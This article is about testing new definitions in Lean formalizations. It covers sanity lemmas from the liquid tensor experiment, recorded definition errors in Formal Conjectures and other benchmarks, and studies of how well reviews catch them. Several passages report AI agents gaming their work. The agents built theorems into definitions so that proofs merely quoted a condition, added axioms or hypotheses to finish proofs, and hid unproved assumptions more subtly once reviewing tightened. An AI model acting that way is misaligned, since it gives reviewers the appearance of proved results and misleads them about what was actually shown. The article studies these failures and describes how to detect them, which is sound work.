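The file on the real numbers contains proofs that Lean's real numbers are a *conditionally complete* ordered field, that every such field is isomorphic to them, and that the isomorphism is unique. An ordered field is conditionally complete if every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and similarly for lower bounds. The rational numbers are not conditionally complete, because the set of rationals whose squares are less than 2 has no rational least upper bound. A reader who accepts this characterization of the real numbers can ignore how Mathlib constructs them. Commelin was pleased that the folder could test Mathlib's definitions as well as the project's own.

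A profinite set is a space that can be approximated by finite sets. For example, the sets of possible first k digits approximate the space of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Formally, a profinite set is a compact, Hausdorff and totally disconnected space. The evidence that Lean's `Profinite` matches this definition comes from unfolding checks in two directions. Every object of `Profinite` has the three properties, and `Profinite.of X` turns any space X that has them into an object of `Profinite`.

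The second direction guards against a definition that is too narrow. If `Profinite` had contained only finite sets, its objects would still have had all three properties, but the theorem would have covered far less than it should. This direction is a weaker formal test than it looks, because Lean checks only that the construction produces *some* profinite set. A function that returned the empty set for every X would also have compiled. To rule this out, the reader has to look up what `Profinite.of` does or add a lemma that the resulting space is X.

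### Condensed abelian groups

Algebraists define Ext in abelian categories, but topological abelian groups do not form one. Clausen and Scholze therefore replaced them with condensed abelian groups. A condensed abelian group F assigns an abelian group F(T) to every profinite set T, and a map from F(T) to F(T′) to every continuous map from T′ to T. For example, a topological abelian group A defines a condensed abelian group F, where F(T) is the group of continuous functions from T to A.

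F must also be a *sheaf*, which means that compatible values on the pieces of a set combine into one value on the whole. Lean's definition expresses this using a Grothendieck topology, which specifies which families of maps count as covering a set. A reader can't easily tell whether the definition specifies the right families.

An equivalence lemma in the examples file replaces the abstract condition with an explicit one. The project proved that F is a sheaf under its definition if and only if F passes the following test. Suppose finitely many profinite sets X₁, …, Xₖ map to a set B and together reach every point of B. For any choice of one element from each F(Xᵢ) such that any two choices agree wherever their sets lie over the same points of B, exactly one element of F(B) must restrict to all the chosen elements. Continuous functions pass this test. For instance, if B consists of two separate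 pieces, a continuous function on each piece gives exactly one continuous function on B.

The lemma rules out one way the theorem could have become trivial. If the definition had let an empty family of maps cover every set, the condition would have required each F(B) to have exactly one element, because with no maps there are no choices to make. Every condensed abelian group, and therefore every Ext group, would then have been zero. The faulty definition could not have satisfied the lemma, because in the explicit condition an empty family reaches no points and so covers only the empty set.

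### The measures

For a finite set S, an element of M(S) assigns a real number xₛ to each point s, and its size is the sum of the terms |xₛ|^p′. For an infinite S, the project uses one such assignment for each finite approximation of S, and requires the assignments to be consistent and their sizes to have a common bound. For example, if S is the set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, each finite beginning gets a number, and the numbers for 010 and 011 must add up to the number for 01.

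Analysts usually define a measure differently, as a continuous linear function μ that takes each continuous function on S to a number, its integral. The examples file constructs a second space in this way. It requires a bound C such that, however one divides S into finitely many separate pieces that are both open and closed,

|μ(V₁)|^p′ + … + |μ(Vₙ)|^p′ ≤ C.

Here μ(Vᵢ) is the integral of the function that equals 1 on the piece Vᵢ and 0 elsewhere. With exponent 1, this condition gives the usual signed Radon measures. Smaller exponents exclude many of them. For example, the uniform measure on sequences of 0s and 1s assigns 2⁻ᵏ to each of the 2ᵏ sets of sequences that share their first k terms, so the sum is 2^(k(1 − p′)), which grows without limit as k increases when p′ < 1.

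The project proved that its M(S) is isomorphic to this second space as a condensed abelian group. This is an equivalence lemma between two largely independent definitions. Since isomorphic objects have isomorphic Ext groups, a reader can also read the theorem as a statement about the analyst's measures and skip the project's construction.

### p-Banach spaces

In an ordinary normed space, doubling a vector doubles its length. In a p-Banach space the rule is ‖a·v‖ = |a|^p·‖v‖, so for p = 1/2 doubling a vector multiplies its length by √2. The file on these spaces contains proofs of this rule and of other expected laws, including the triangle inequality, continuity of scalar multiplication, and completeness. It also contains an example, the space of real sequences a₀, a₁, a₂, … for which the sum of |aᵢ|^p is finite.

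The example matters because a definition can satisfy all the laws and still exclude almost everything. Suppose an author had kept the ordinary rule ‖a·v‖ = |a|·‖v‖ alongside the new one. For p = 1/2 and a = 2, the two rules give 2‖v‖ = √2·‖v‖, so every vector has length 0 and the space contains only the zero vector. All the laws would still hold, but the theorem would be trivial for every p below 1, since Extⁱ(M(S), 0) is always zero. The space of sequences contains nonzero vectors, so it could not have satisfied this definition.

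One example cannot show that the definition admits every p-Banach space, and the Lean community describes no general converse like the one for profinite sets. A definition that also required the space to be separable (to have a countable dense subset) would have passed every check in the file, and the theorem would then have covered fewer spaces than its informal version.

### Three tests of Ext

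Mathlib already had a definition of Ext for pairs of objects, but the project also needed Ext for complexes, which are sequences of objects connected by maps, so it made a new definition. Commelin (2022), in *Ext*, asked in March whether anyone could prove that the two versions agreed, and Topaz replied that nobody could yet. The project proved three other results for the examples folder.

The first check is that Ext⁰(X, Y) is isomorphic to Hom(X, Y). An Ext that is zero in every degree fails this check, because Hom(Z, Z) contains multiplication by each integer and so is not zero. But the theorem concerns only the degrees i ≥ 1, so an Ext that equals Hom in degree 0 and is zero in all higher degrees would pass the check and still make the theorem trivial.

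The second result is that Ext¹(Z/n, Z/n) is isomorphic to Z/n for every natural number n other than 0. The case n = 2 is the example with Z/4 and the group of pairs, and both faulty definitions fail it. The case n = 1 would not have exposed the faults, because Z/1 has only one element and so the correct answer is also zero. The result excludes n = 0 because Z/0 is the group of all integers, and Ext¹(Z, Z) = 0.

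This computation covers one degree and one family of ordinary abelian groups, while the theorem covers every positive degree and concerns condensed abelian groups. A definition of Ext that was correct in degrees 0 and 1 but gave zero from degree 2 on would pass every test on ordinary abelian groups, because their Ext groups do vanish from degree 2 on, as Riou (2025) recalls in *Formalization of derived categories in Lean/Mathlib*. Ext groups need not vanish in other settings. For example, in the category of abelian groups in which four times any element is 0, Extⁱ(Z/2, Z/2) is Z/2 in every degree.

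The third result covers every degree at once. It uses δ-functors, which describe how the values of a construction such as Ext on related groups fit together. Suppose that B contains A, and that C is what B becomes when every element of A counts as zero. A δ-functor of the relevant kind is a family T⁰, T¹, T², … with connecting maps that join the groups for A, B and C into one long sequence:

T⁰(C) → T⁰(B) → T⁰(A) → T¹(C) → T¹(B) → T¹(A) → T²(C) → …

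This sequence must be *exact*, which means that each map sends to zero exactly the elements that come from the map before it. For example, let B be the integers, A the even integers and C = Z/2, and let T⁰ be Hom(−, Z/2). The map from A to Z/2 that sends 2 to 1 doesn't extend to B, because 2 = 1 + 1 and any map from B to Z/2 sends 1 + 1 to 0. So it doesn't come from T⁰(B), and by exactness the next map must send it to a nonzero element of T¹(Z/2). Therefore a δ-functor that starts with Hom(−, Z/2) cannot be zero in degree 1.

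Under the Stacks project's *Definition 12.12.3*, a δ-functor T is *universal* if every map from T⁰ to the degree-0 part of another δ-functor extends in exactly one way to maps in all degrees. The liquid tensor experiment proved that its Ext(−, Y) is universal for every Y.

Together with the result in degree 0, this characterizes Ext. Suppose that E is another universal δ-functor that starts with Hom(−, Y). The identity on Hom(−, Y) extends to maps from Ext to E and from E to Ext. Composing them gives a map from Ext to itself that is the identity in degree 0, so by uniqueness it equals the identity on Ext. The same argument applies to E, so Ext and E are isomorphic in every degree. This result holds in every abelian category with enough projectives (the objects that the project used to compute Ext), including the category of condensed abelian groups.

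The result in degree 0 is necessary to rule out the family that is zero in every degree. That family is also a universal δ-functor, because there is only one map from the zero group to any other group, but it doesn't have Hom in degree 0.

| Test | Ext zero in every degree | Zero above degree 0 | Zero above degree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ext⁰(X, Y) ≅ Hom(X, Y) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ext¹(Z/1, Z/1) ≅ Z/1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
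| Ext¹(Z/2, Z/2) ≅ Z/2 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Universal δ-functor that starts with Hom | Fails | Fails | Fails |

These checks all concern the project's definition `Ext'`, so the file also contains an unfolding check that the symbol `Ext` in the final theorem stands for `Ext'`. Without it, the theorem's custom notation could have referred to an untested definition.

The proof of the main theorem did not need the universal property. Commelin (2021), in *delta functors*, had decided not to prove even that Ext is a δ-functor, because the main argument needed the long exact sequence only for individual cases, not its compatibility with maps between them. The project went back to this after finishing, purely to test the definition. Topaz finished the proof two days after he and Commelin agreed on the plan.

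Other properties had been stated early on. Commelin and Topaz recommend stating the expected lemmas before writing the definition, with `sorry` in place of both the definition and the proofs. For Ext, these lemmas included the isomorphism with Hom and the long exact sequence. Other contributors could use them immediately, and proofs that relied only on the lemmas should have kept working when the project extended Ext from objects to complexes.

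### What the tests left open

Topaz asked on the chat server whether anyone was still unconvinced. Reid Barton wondered whether the condition "Extⁱ(A, B) = 0 for all i ≥ 1" had an elementary reformulation, as it does for i = 1, where it means every extension is trivial. A reformulation for every i would have let readers bypass the definition of Ext, but nobody offered one.

Commelin acknowledged that the tests were not a complete specification. The project had proved the universal property of Ext(X, Y) in the first variable but not in the second. This gap doesn't matter for the theorem, which claims only that some of the groups Extⁱ(X, Y) are zero, because for each fixed Y the property in X already determines all of these groups. It would matter for studying how the groups change as Y varies.

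The definition of δ-functors is a more serious gap. Mathlib had none in 2022, so the strongest test of one new definition depended on another from the same project. If this definition had left out the connecting maps and the long sequence, any family of functors would have counted as a δ-functor. The universal family that starts with Hom would then have been zero in all higher degrees, which is the error the test was meant to exclude. A careful reader therefore has to check the definition of δ-functors as well. The computation of Ext¹(Z/n, Z/n) provides some independent protection, since its statement doesn't mention δ-functors.

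The project also deliberately handled size differently from Clausen and Scholze. A condensed abelian group has a value for every profinite set, but there are too many profinite sets to form a set. Clausen and Scholze therefore limit the size of the profinite sets. The project instead used Lean's hierarchy of universes, in which each level contains the collections that are too large for the level below. Its profinite sets are at level 0, and the values of a condensed abelian group are groups at level 1. This approach is closer to the *pyknotic* sets of Clark Barwick and Peter Haine.

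Strictly speaking, the formal theorem is therefore about objects closely related to those in Scholze's lectures. According to Commelin and Topaz, condensed and pyknotic objects differ only in such set-theoretic matters, and few mathematicians would object to the substitution. But the Lean community refers readers to the literature, not to a Lean proof, for the comparison.

### Replacements in Mathlib

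Mathlib now has condensed sets and a new Ext, but both replace the project's versions. *Towards solid abelian groups* (2023) describes the project as in some sense too big for Mathlib and says its members understandably concentrated on completing the theorem. Another reason, according to Asgeirsson, Brasca and colleagues (2024) in *Categorical Foundations of Formalized Condensed Mathematics*, is that the project had stated and proved many of its results in an ad hoc way that didn't apply elsewhere.

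Mathlib now contains a rebuilt, more general version of the foundations. Its definition of a condensed set uses all compact Hausdorff spaces, whereas the project used only profinite ones. An equivalence lemma in Mathlib connects the two approaches, and another theorem gives an explicit sheaf condition, like the one in the examples folder. Mathlib's *Condensed Objects* also notes that its treatment of size is closer to Barwick and Haine's.

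The project had defined Ext only for abelian categories with enough projectives. Riou constructed derived categories for every abelian category, and Mathlib adopted a new definition of Ext based on them, which also has long exact sequences. In November 2025 the library still contained an older definition, which Riou planned to remove once the new Ext supported the same computations (*New API for Ext and projective/injective resolutions*, 2025). These accounts cover the general machinery but not the measure spaces or p-Banach spaces, which are more specific to the theorem.

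The project's tests therefore apply to the Ext in its own theorem and not automatically to Mathlib's. Anyone restating the theorem with Mathlib's current definitions would have to repeat the tests for Mathlib's Ext or prove that it agrees with the project's.

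## New definitions that were wrong, and how the errors were found

The definitions in the liquid tensor experiment passed their tests, but other projects have recorded errors in definitions they wrote for a single benchmark, textbook or problem. Most of these errors involve a special case such as 0, or a condition that appears far from the rest of the definition in the source.

### Odd coefficients and polynomial growth

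Two examples mentioned earlier come from Google DeepMind's repository of open problems. `HasOddCoeffs` was meant to hold for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the zero coefficients above the degree to be odd, so no polynomial satisfied it.

This mistake makes hard theorems about such polynomials trivial. For example, mathematicians have solved Lehmer's problem, which concerns how close to 1 a certain measure of a polynomial's roots can come, for polynomials of this kind. The real proof is hard, but with the faulty definition one could prove the result just by pointing out that some coefficient is 0. The mistake also makes any claim that such a polynomial *exists* false, and anyone could refute it in a few lines.

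The simplest sanity lemma is that the constant polynomial 1 has odd coefficients. The proof fails at the coefficient of x because it requires showing that 0 is odd.

The corrected definition requires the coefficients to be odd only up to the polynomial's degree. Requiring only the *nonzero* coefficients to be odd would also have admitted the polynomial 1, but it would have wrongly admitted x² + 1, whose middle coefficient is 0. This makes x² + 1 a useful non-example. The zero polynomial is also worth testing. The correction uses Mathlib's `natDegree`, which is 0 for the zero polynomial, so the constant term must be odd. That term is 0, which is even, so the zero polynomial is excluded. With `degree`, which is −∞ for the zero polynomial, there would have been no coefficients to check, and the zero polynomial would have qualified.

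`HasPolynomialGrowth` also required its bound to hold at n = 0, which excluded every infinite group. Finite groups still qualified with exponent 0, because 0⁰ is 1 in Lean.

Gromov's theorem states that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. (Nilpotent groups are close to commutative ones.) If "polynomial growth" means "finite", the theorem is false, because the integers are nilpotent but infinite. Only the deduction from polynomial growth to a nilpotent subgroup still holds, and it is trivial, because the subgroup containing only the identity is nilpotent and has finite index in any finite group.

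There is also a long-standing question of whether a finitely *presented* group, one described by finitely many generators and equations, can grow faster than every polynomial but slower than every exponential. If a version of this question had used the faulty definition to exclude polynomial growth, the integers would have been an easy example, because they would not have counted as having polynomial growth and they don't grow exponentially.

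The easiest sanity lemma that would catch this error is that the integers have polynomial growth. Testing a finite group looks even simpler but would not catch it, because every finite group satisfies the faulty definition.

*Formal Conjectures* classifies both mistakes as semantic errors, which arise when an author overlooks how Lean represents types or operations. It links to the relevant pull requests for each but does not explain how the mistakes were found.

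### Conditions without a name

An author who needs a concept only once may write its condition directly into the statement. The condition serves as a definition, but it has no name, docstring or lemmas of its own, so people are less likely to test it.

One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems stated in Lean, involves the smallest period N of a sequence W. The formal statement required that no N′ below N be a period of W. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that this made the hypotheses impossible to satisfy. When N is positive, N′ can be 0, and 0 is a period of every sequence because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. A prover could therefore derive a contradiction from the hypotheses and finish the problem without any combinatorics.

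Requiring N′ to be positive fixes the condition. Testing the definition on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, whose smallest period should be 2, would have exposed the error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case in an audit of five benchmarks. For the audit, they also wrote a program that looks for theorems with contradictory hypotheses.

Erdős Problem 918 is about infinite graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give any two points joined by an edge different colours. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂, in increasing order. Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀. An internal draft of the Lean statement required *exactly* ℵ₀.

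No graph with ℵ₂ points can satisfy the draft's condition. If one did, ℵ₀ colours would be enough for any ℵ₁ of its points, so some colour would occur on ℵ₁ points. No two of those points would be joined by an edge, so they would form a subgraph with ℵ₁ points and chromatic number 1, but the condition requires ℵ₀. The answer to the draft's question is therefore "no", but this does not answer the intended question.

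The project discovered the ambiguity through such trivial solutions. AlphaProof found one for induced subgraphs, which keep every connection between the chosen points, as in the argument above. Commenters on the Erdős problems website found one for subgraphs in general. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the original 1968 paper has "at most", but a 1969 paper by Erdős does not. A good sanity lemma is that a graph with ℵ₂ points and no connections satisfies the condition on subgraphs. This lemma holds for "at most" and fails for "exactly".

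A misplaced parenthesis caused the error in Problem 1054. For a certain function f, Erdős asked whether the limsup of f(n)/n is infinite, that is, whether the ratio is unbounded. The Lean text took the limsup of the *claim* "f(n)/n = ∞" instead of the number f(n)/n. Lean accepts this because truth values are also ordered, with false below true, so they have a limsup too. This made the statement mean that f(n)/n *equals* infinity for infinitely many n, which is false for any function with finite values. Testing the expression on f(n) = n², for which the intended statement is true, would have revealed the mistake.

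In Problem 728, the formal text matched the written problem, but the written problem was incomplete. The task was to find numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b is greater than n + C·log n. If n = 1 and b = a + 1, with a larger than ε, the divisibility condition is that a!·(a + 1)! divides (2a)!. This is always true, because the quotient is a Catalan number, which is an integer. Since log 1 = 0, the last condition becomes 2a + 1 > 1, which also holds.

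The missing condition was an *upper* limit of the form a + b < n + C′·log n. The repository's corrected version includes it and restricts the question to small values of ε. At n = 1 the new limit would require a + b < 1, so the easy solution no longer works. Trying the smallest possible n is a quick test for a problem of this type, whether the mistake is in the Lean text or in its source.

### A rule without its side condition

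AI agents face the same difficulties when they translate a whole textbook. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents and human experts translated Jean Gallier's logic textbook into Lean. Much of the book is about formal proof systems, so the Lean version must define such a system before anyone can prove theorems about it.

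Gallier's systems work with *sequents*, which have formulas on both sides of an arrow. A sequent is valid if, whenever all the formulas on the left are true, at least one on the right is true. A derivation starts from obviously valid sequents, such as those with the same formula on both sides, and applies rules to get new ones.

One of the rules expresses a familiar way of arguing. To prove that all numbers have a property, take an arbitrary number y and show that y has it. Formally, the rule replaces A(y) on the right of a sequent with ∀x A(x), "for every x, A(x)". The new sequent must not mention y as a free variable, because y would then not be arbitrary. Logicians call this the *eigenvariable condition*. Without it, a false claim takes two lines:

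1. P(y) → P(y), an obvious sequent.
2. P(y) → ∀x P(x), by the rule.

If P(y) means "y is even", the second line is the claim that if y is even, then every number is even. The eigenvariable condition blocks this step because y still occurs on the left.

The agent that formalized the rule left the condition out. According to Feng and colleagues, the textbook's definition is long and gives the condition only at the end. Lean accepted the rule, and the project's earlier checks missed the omission. While proving a later theorem, an agent repeatedly failed on the cases from this rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can then trace the dependencies back to the rule and correct it.

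The paper's illustration of the case lists a second missing condition, which prevents a clash between variables. Let A(x) be "for every y, if P(x) then P(y)". Carelessly replacing x with y gives "for every y, if P(y) then P(y)", which is always true. The rule would then yield "for every x and y, if P(x) then P(y)", which is false if P means "is even". The eigenvariable condition doesn't prevent this, because y is not free in the conclusion.

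Because of the omissions, *soundness*, the claim that every derivable sequent is valid, is false. *Completeness*, the claim that every valid sequent is derivable, is still true because every correct derivation remains available, so proving only completeness would not have revealed an error. Lean itself remains consistent, because the proof system is only an object that Lean's theorems describe.

The easiest test is to try to derive P(y) → ∀x P(x) in Lean. If the two-line derivation compiles, the rule is wrong. Proving that this sequent is *not* derivable would take more work, because the proof has to cover every possible derivation. A better lemma to keep in the project is that if the rule's premise is valid, so is its conclusion. The proof of this lemma involves no other rule, and it fails if either condition is missing.

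An overlooked assumption can also break completeness. In an earlier chapter, a sentence of ordinary prose restricts the logical connectives for the rest of the section, and the eight rules that follow cover only the permitted ones. If an agent ignored that sentence and allowed formulas with "if and only if", which has no rule, the formula "p if and only if p" would be valid but have no derivation. The project avoided this by defining a separate type for the restricted formulas. Feng and colleagues report that agents often missed such assumptions, and that the resulting theorems were found to be unprovable only when someone later tried to prove them.

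Agents also tended to work around a wrong definition they inherited, because rewriting it would have taken more effort. Later work then relied on that definition, and the project eventually had to undo all of it. The project now looks for counterexamples and strange objects that satisfy a definition before attempting the proofs that depend on it. It also checks that each repair has not made a claim narrower than the textbook's. For example, forbidding free variables anywhere in the new sequent would block the derivation above, but it would also rule out many correct uses of the rule.

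### Simpler objects under the same name

In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of AI agents to translate 26 textbooks into Lean. Some agents replaced a difficult object, such as a manifold or a scheme (the basic kind of space in modern algebraic geometry), with a much simpler one. One such replacement could spoil many later statements.

Rammal and colleagues describe the pattern without giving an example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose an agent defines an n-dimensional manifold as an open region of ℝⁿ, ordinary n-dimensional space. Every such region is a manifold, so many true theorems about manifolds remain true. But the surface of a sphere no longer counts, because it is not an open region of the plane. Whitney's theorem, that every smooth manifold fits inside some ordinary space, becomes trivial, because an open region already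 lies inside one.

Trying to prove that the sphere is a manifold would expose the error in this definition. A similar test for schemes is the projective line, which can be built from two simple "affine" schemes but is not itself affine. If an agent had defined schemes as affine schemes, its definition would exclude the projective line. In both cases, the useful example is the simplest object that requires the general definition.

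The agents also built theorems into definitions. Suppose a textbook proves that the size of a subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the group. An agent could make this a condition in its definition of a finite group, then "prove" the theorem by quoting the condition. The definition still covers the right groups, but nobody has proved that it does, and showing that any example satisfies it now requires the missing proof. Constructing one ordinary object from its usual data is therefore a good sanity lemma.

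The project looks for these patterns using AI reviewers and a program that flags suspicious code. For example, the program flags proofs that only return one of their assumptions, and new structures with no example in the project. Some flagged code is legitimate. Rammal and colleagues report that stricter reviewing reduced the cheating but also led agents to hide unproved assumptions in subtler ways.

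Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed the project's translation of Richard Stanley's lecture notes on algebraic combinatorics and found a definition that was wrong because it omitted one condition. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a *nonzero* vector v such that Mv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. The predicate `IsEigenvectorYoung` contained the equation but did not require v to be nonzero. The zero vector satisfies the equation for every λ, so under this definition every number has an eigenvector.

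With only this predicate, a theorem that certain numbers are eigenvalues is trivial, and a theorem that there are no others is false. The relevant theorem in the project also depended on an axiom the agents had added, and the reviewers rejected the theorem for several reasons, including the missing condition. Axioms make such errors more dangerous. A wrong definition cannot create a contradiction by itself, but an axiom that matrices have only finitely many eigenvalues would create one if it used this predicate.

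The simplest sanity lemma is that the zero vector is not an eigenvector. The agents could also have used Mathlib's `HasEigenvector`, which requires the vector to be nonzero.

The same review covered a definition that was unusual but correct. Stanley defines *q-binomial coefficients*, polynomials related to the binomial coefficients, by a formula with a fraction. The agents instead defined them by a rule, proved later in the notes as a lemma, that computes each coefficient from smaller ones. The agents also proved a theorem relating their definition to the fraction, so a reader can check that the two agree.

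A standard Young tableau is a way of writing the numbers 1 to n in a diagram of n boxes so that they increase along every row and down every column. The agents defined the number of tableaux as the number of ways to build the diagram one box at a time. The reviewers agreed that the two counts are equal, but the project doesn't define the tableaux themselves or prove that the counts match.

A later theorem provides some evidence that the count is right. It states that the squares of the numbers of tableaux for all diagrams with n boxes add up to n!. For n = 3, the three diagrams have 1, 2 and 1 tableaux, and 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 = 3!. But a definition that gave the same diagrams 2, 1 and 1 tableaux would have the same total, so the theorem does not fully determine the definition.

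### Old encodings of perfect sets

Sometimes a benchmark contains a new definition only because the library had none at the time. A *perfect set* is a closed set without isolated points, such as the interval from 0 to 1. One exercise in the benchmark ProofNet is to prove that every closed set in a suitable kind of space is the union of a perfect set and a countable one. Mathlib had no definition of perfect sets when ProofNet appeared, so ProofNet required a set to be closed and equal to its set of cluster points. A later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, mathematicians can move freely between the two forms on paper, but in Lean someone first has to prove them equivalent.

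Such a proof would also guard against confusion over the term "cluster point". Many textbooks call x a cluster point of a set only if the set has points *other than x* arbitrarily close to x. Mathlib's `ClusterPt` lets x itself count. Every point of a set is then a cluster point, even if it is isolated, and every closed set equals its set of cluster points. A definition of perfect sets based on `ClusterPt` would therefore include all closed sets. The exercise would then be trivial, since any closed set is the union of itself and the empty set.

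The sanity lemma is that a single point on the real line is not a perfect set. An author who tested only the interval from 0 to 1 would not find the error.

### Grouping the errors by symptom

The symptom people notice depends on what they try to prove. With the faulty `HasOddCoeffs`, a theorem about all such polynomials is too easy to prove, a claim that one exists is false, and the simplest example is impossible to prove. The table therefore groups the cases by the symptom that revealed the error or could reveal it.

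| Symptom | Cases | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove a basic fact | The rule without the eigenvariable condition; polynomial growth, if someone tests the integers | A hard proof, a missing lemma, an error in the source |
| A hard theorem falls too easily | Odd coefficients; the smallest period; Problem 728; simplified manifolds | An unexpectedly short proof, or a library theorem that does most of the work |
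| A trivial case refutes a conjecture | Problem 1054; "exactly ℵ₀" in Problem 918 | A conjecture that really is false |
| No symptom | The eigenvector predicate; the faulty rule, if someone proves only completeness | None |

A failed proof is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because the error may be in a definition or in the theorem itself. In *Logic for Computer Science*, a definition was missing a condition. In Stanley's notes, the definitions were standard, but a theorem of Kronecker was false as printed. The printed theorem was that certain complex numbers at distance 1 from zero must be roots of unity, which are numbers with some positive power equal to 1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 satisfies the printed conditions, since 3² + 4² = 5², but no positive power of it is 1. The Lean version adds the missing hypothesis that the number is an algebraic integer. Changing the definition of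 a root of unity to make the printed theorem true would have been a mistake.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, met the same ambiguity while formalizing parts of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread across many books and papers. A correct statement may look unprovable because an earlier result is missing, or because two sources use the same name for different objects. Feng and colleagues therefore try to prove a statement's negation after several attempts to prove the statement have failed. If they succeed, the statement is false as written, and a reviewer can look for the cause.

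A counterexample is more informative to the reviewer because it is a specific object. For example, the solution with n = 1 in Problem 728 makes the missing upper limit easy to see. A short proof can be equally informative if it uses a contradiction between the hypotheses, because the author can then look for the hypothesis that excluded the ordinary examples.

These symptoms appear only when someone attempts a proof. The open problems in the Formal Conjectures repository have `sorry` in place of a proof, so a wrong definition can go unnoticed if it has no sanity lemmas and no prover has made progress on the problem. In a project with finished proofs, a workaround can remove the symptom. For example, an agent may complete a proof by adding a hypothesis to the lemma, which leaves the definition wrong and makes the lemma cover less than it should.

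Errors that cause no visible failure are the most likely to spread. Nie and colleagues warn that a translation may describe the wrong object, pass Lean's checks and enter later work unnoticed. The reviewers of Stanley's notes found the eigenvector error by comparing the Lean text with the original, rather than through a failed proof. Such errors are probably more common than the recorded cases suggest, because people can record only the ones they notice.

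## How well reviews and sanity lemmas catch wrong definitions

Several studies from 2026 bear on how well reviews and sanity lemmas catch wrong definitions, but none tested this directly. They measured how many errors a project corrected, whether later theorems could use a definition, or how often a language model's judgments matched those of human reviewers. A direct test would take a few hundred new definitions, add sanity lemmas to half of them, and have experts count the wrong definitions in each half.

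### Thousands of tests and 291 corrections

The Formal Conjectures repository has an explicit policy that contributors should supply each new definition with proved test lemmas and with "API statements", which are general lemmas meant for reuse. The 2026 version of *Formal Conjectures* counts 7,559 statements, of which 2,144 are tests and 608 are API statements, or 36.4% together. About 98% of both kinds have a proof. Proofs matter because an unproved test may be false and so provide no check on the definition.

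The tests are spread very unevenly. The part of the repository that draws on the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences has 345 research problems and 1,455 supporting statements, about four for each problem. The Erdős problems have 2,770 research statements and 654 supporting ones, about one for every four. Supporting statements also include 242 textbook results. The encyclopedia's ready-made lists of terms probably explain the difference. The overall figure of 36.4% is therefore a poor guide to how well a typical definition in the Erdős collection has been tested.

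The maintainers have also corrected 291 unfaithful statements and sorted them by cause.

| Type of error | Typical cause | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | A wrong quantifier or connective, or a hypothesis left out | 140 | 48% |
| Semantic | A misunderstanding of Lean's types or operations | 103 | 35% |
| Implicit convention | A condition that the source takes for granted | 23 | 8% |
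| Reporting | A later text that changed the original problem | 15 | 5% |
| Syntactic | A misplaced parenthesis | 9 | 3% |
| Mathematical | A mistake in the original problem | 1 | 0.3% |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the source was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translation. Someone who compared the source and its translation closely enough could have found the error.

The table covers statements in general, and *Formal Conjectures* does not report how many of the errors were in definitions. Some were, such as the errors in the definitions of odd coefficients and polynomial growth. But a misrepresentation error may also be a missing hypothesis in a theorem whose definitions are all correct, and no sanity lemma about those definitions would expose it. So one can't treat the 140 misrepresentation errors as failures of testing or assume that more testing would have prevented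 them.

Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives 3.8%, but this omits undiscovered errors, so it is not an error rate. The paper also doesn't compare definitions with and without tests, and such a comparison could mislead. Tests expose errors, so well-tested definitions might have more recorded corrections. Contributors may also write more tests for the definitions they find hardest, which are more likely to be wrong to begin with.

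### A random sample of reviewed statements

A random sample gives a better idea of how many errors remain after review. For their first frozen release, the maintainers drew 100 statements at random from those not marked as open problems. The sample contained 50 solved research problems, 34 tests, 9 API statements and 7 textbook results. The audit mentioned earlier found at least 14 unfaithful statements in this sample. It combined corrections already made in the repository with checks by people and language models.

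Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problem. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Because the sample was 100, sampling error alone means the error rate for the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The auditors may also have missed some errors.

The repository requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. One unfaithful statement in seven is therefore a high rate, although many of the problems are unusually difficult to state. The audit doesn't show how many of the 14 errors came from a definition, or whether those definitions had tests.

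The same sample offers a small test of whether automated provers can detect errors. AlphaProof attempted each of the 100 statements ten times with a small search budget and ten more with a budget 16 times larger. It disproved none of them, although four were unprovable as written. The version tested was fairly small and lacked the extra training on each problem that the full version can use. The maintainers don't report what share of misstated problems their provers miss.

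Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 benchmark problems that were provably defective, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Because each prover still failed on at least 17 of the 20 corrected statements, a prover's failure gives little reason to suspect that a statement is wrong.

### Whether later theorems can use a definition

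*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReuseBench, a benchmark of eight mathematical theories, including Markov chains, error-correcting codes and the price of anarchy (how much a system loses when everyone in it acts selfishly). Mathlib covers related subjects but lacks most of these theories' central concepts, so an AI system has to write new definitions.

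The benchmark has 102 definitions and 410 later statements in five layers. The first layer contains basic properties, the second mostly textbook exercises, the third intermediate lemmas, the fourth the main results of the theory, and the fifth research-level theorems.

Five AI models wrote Lean definitions and helper lemmas for each theory. A separate run of GPT 5.6 Sol, one of the five models, then formalized the later statements one layer at a time, without proving them. It had to report every statement that the definitions allowed it to formalize only by revising a definition, writing a wrapper around one, or stating the theorem unfaithfully. Pan and colleagues call each such statement a *witness* against the definitions. The *witness rate* of a layer is the share of its statements that are witnesses, and a set of definitions is *compatible* only if it has no witnesses in any layer.

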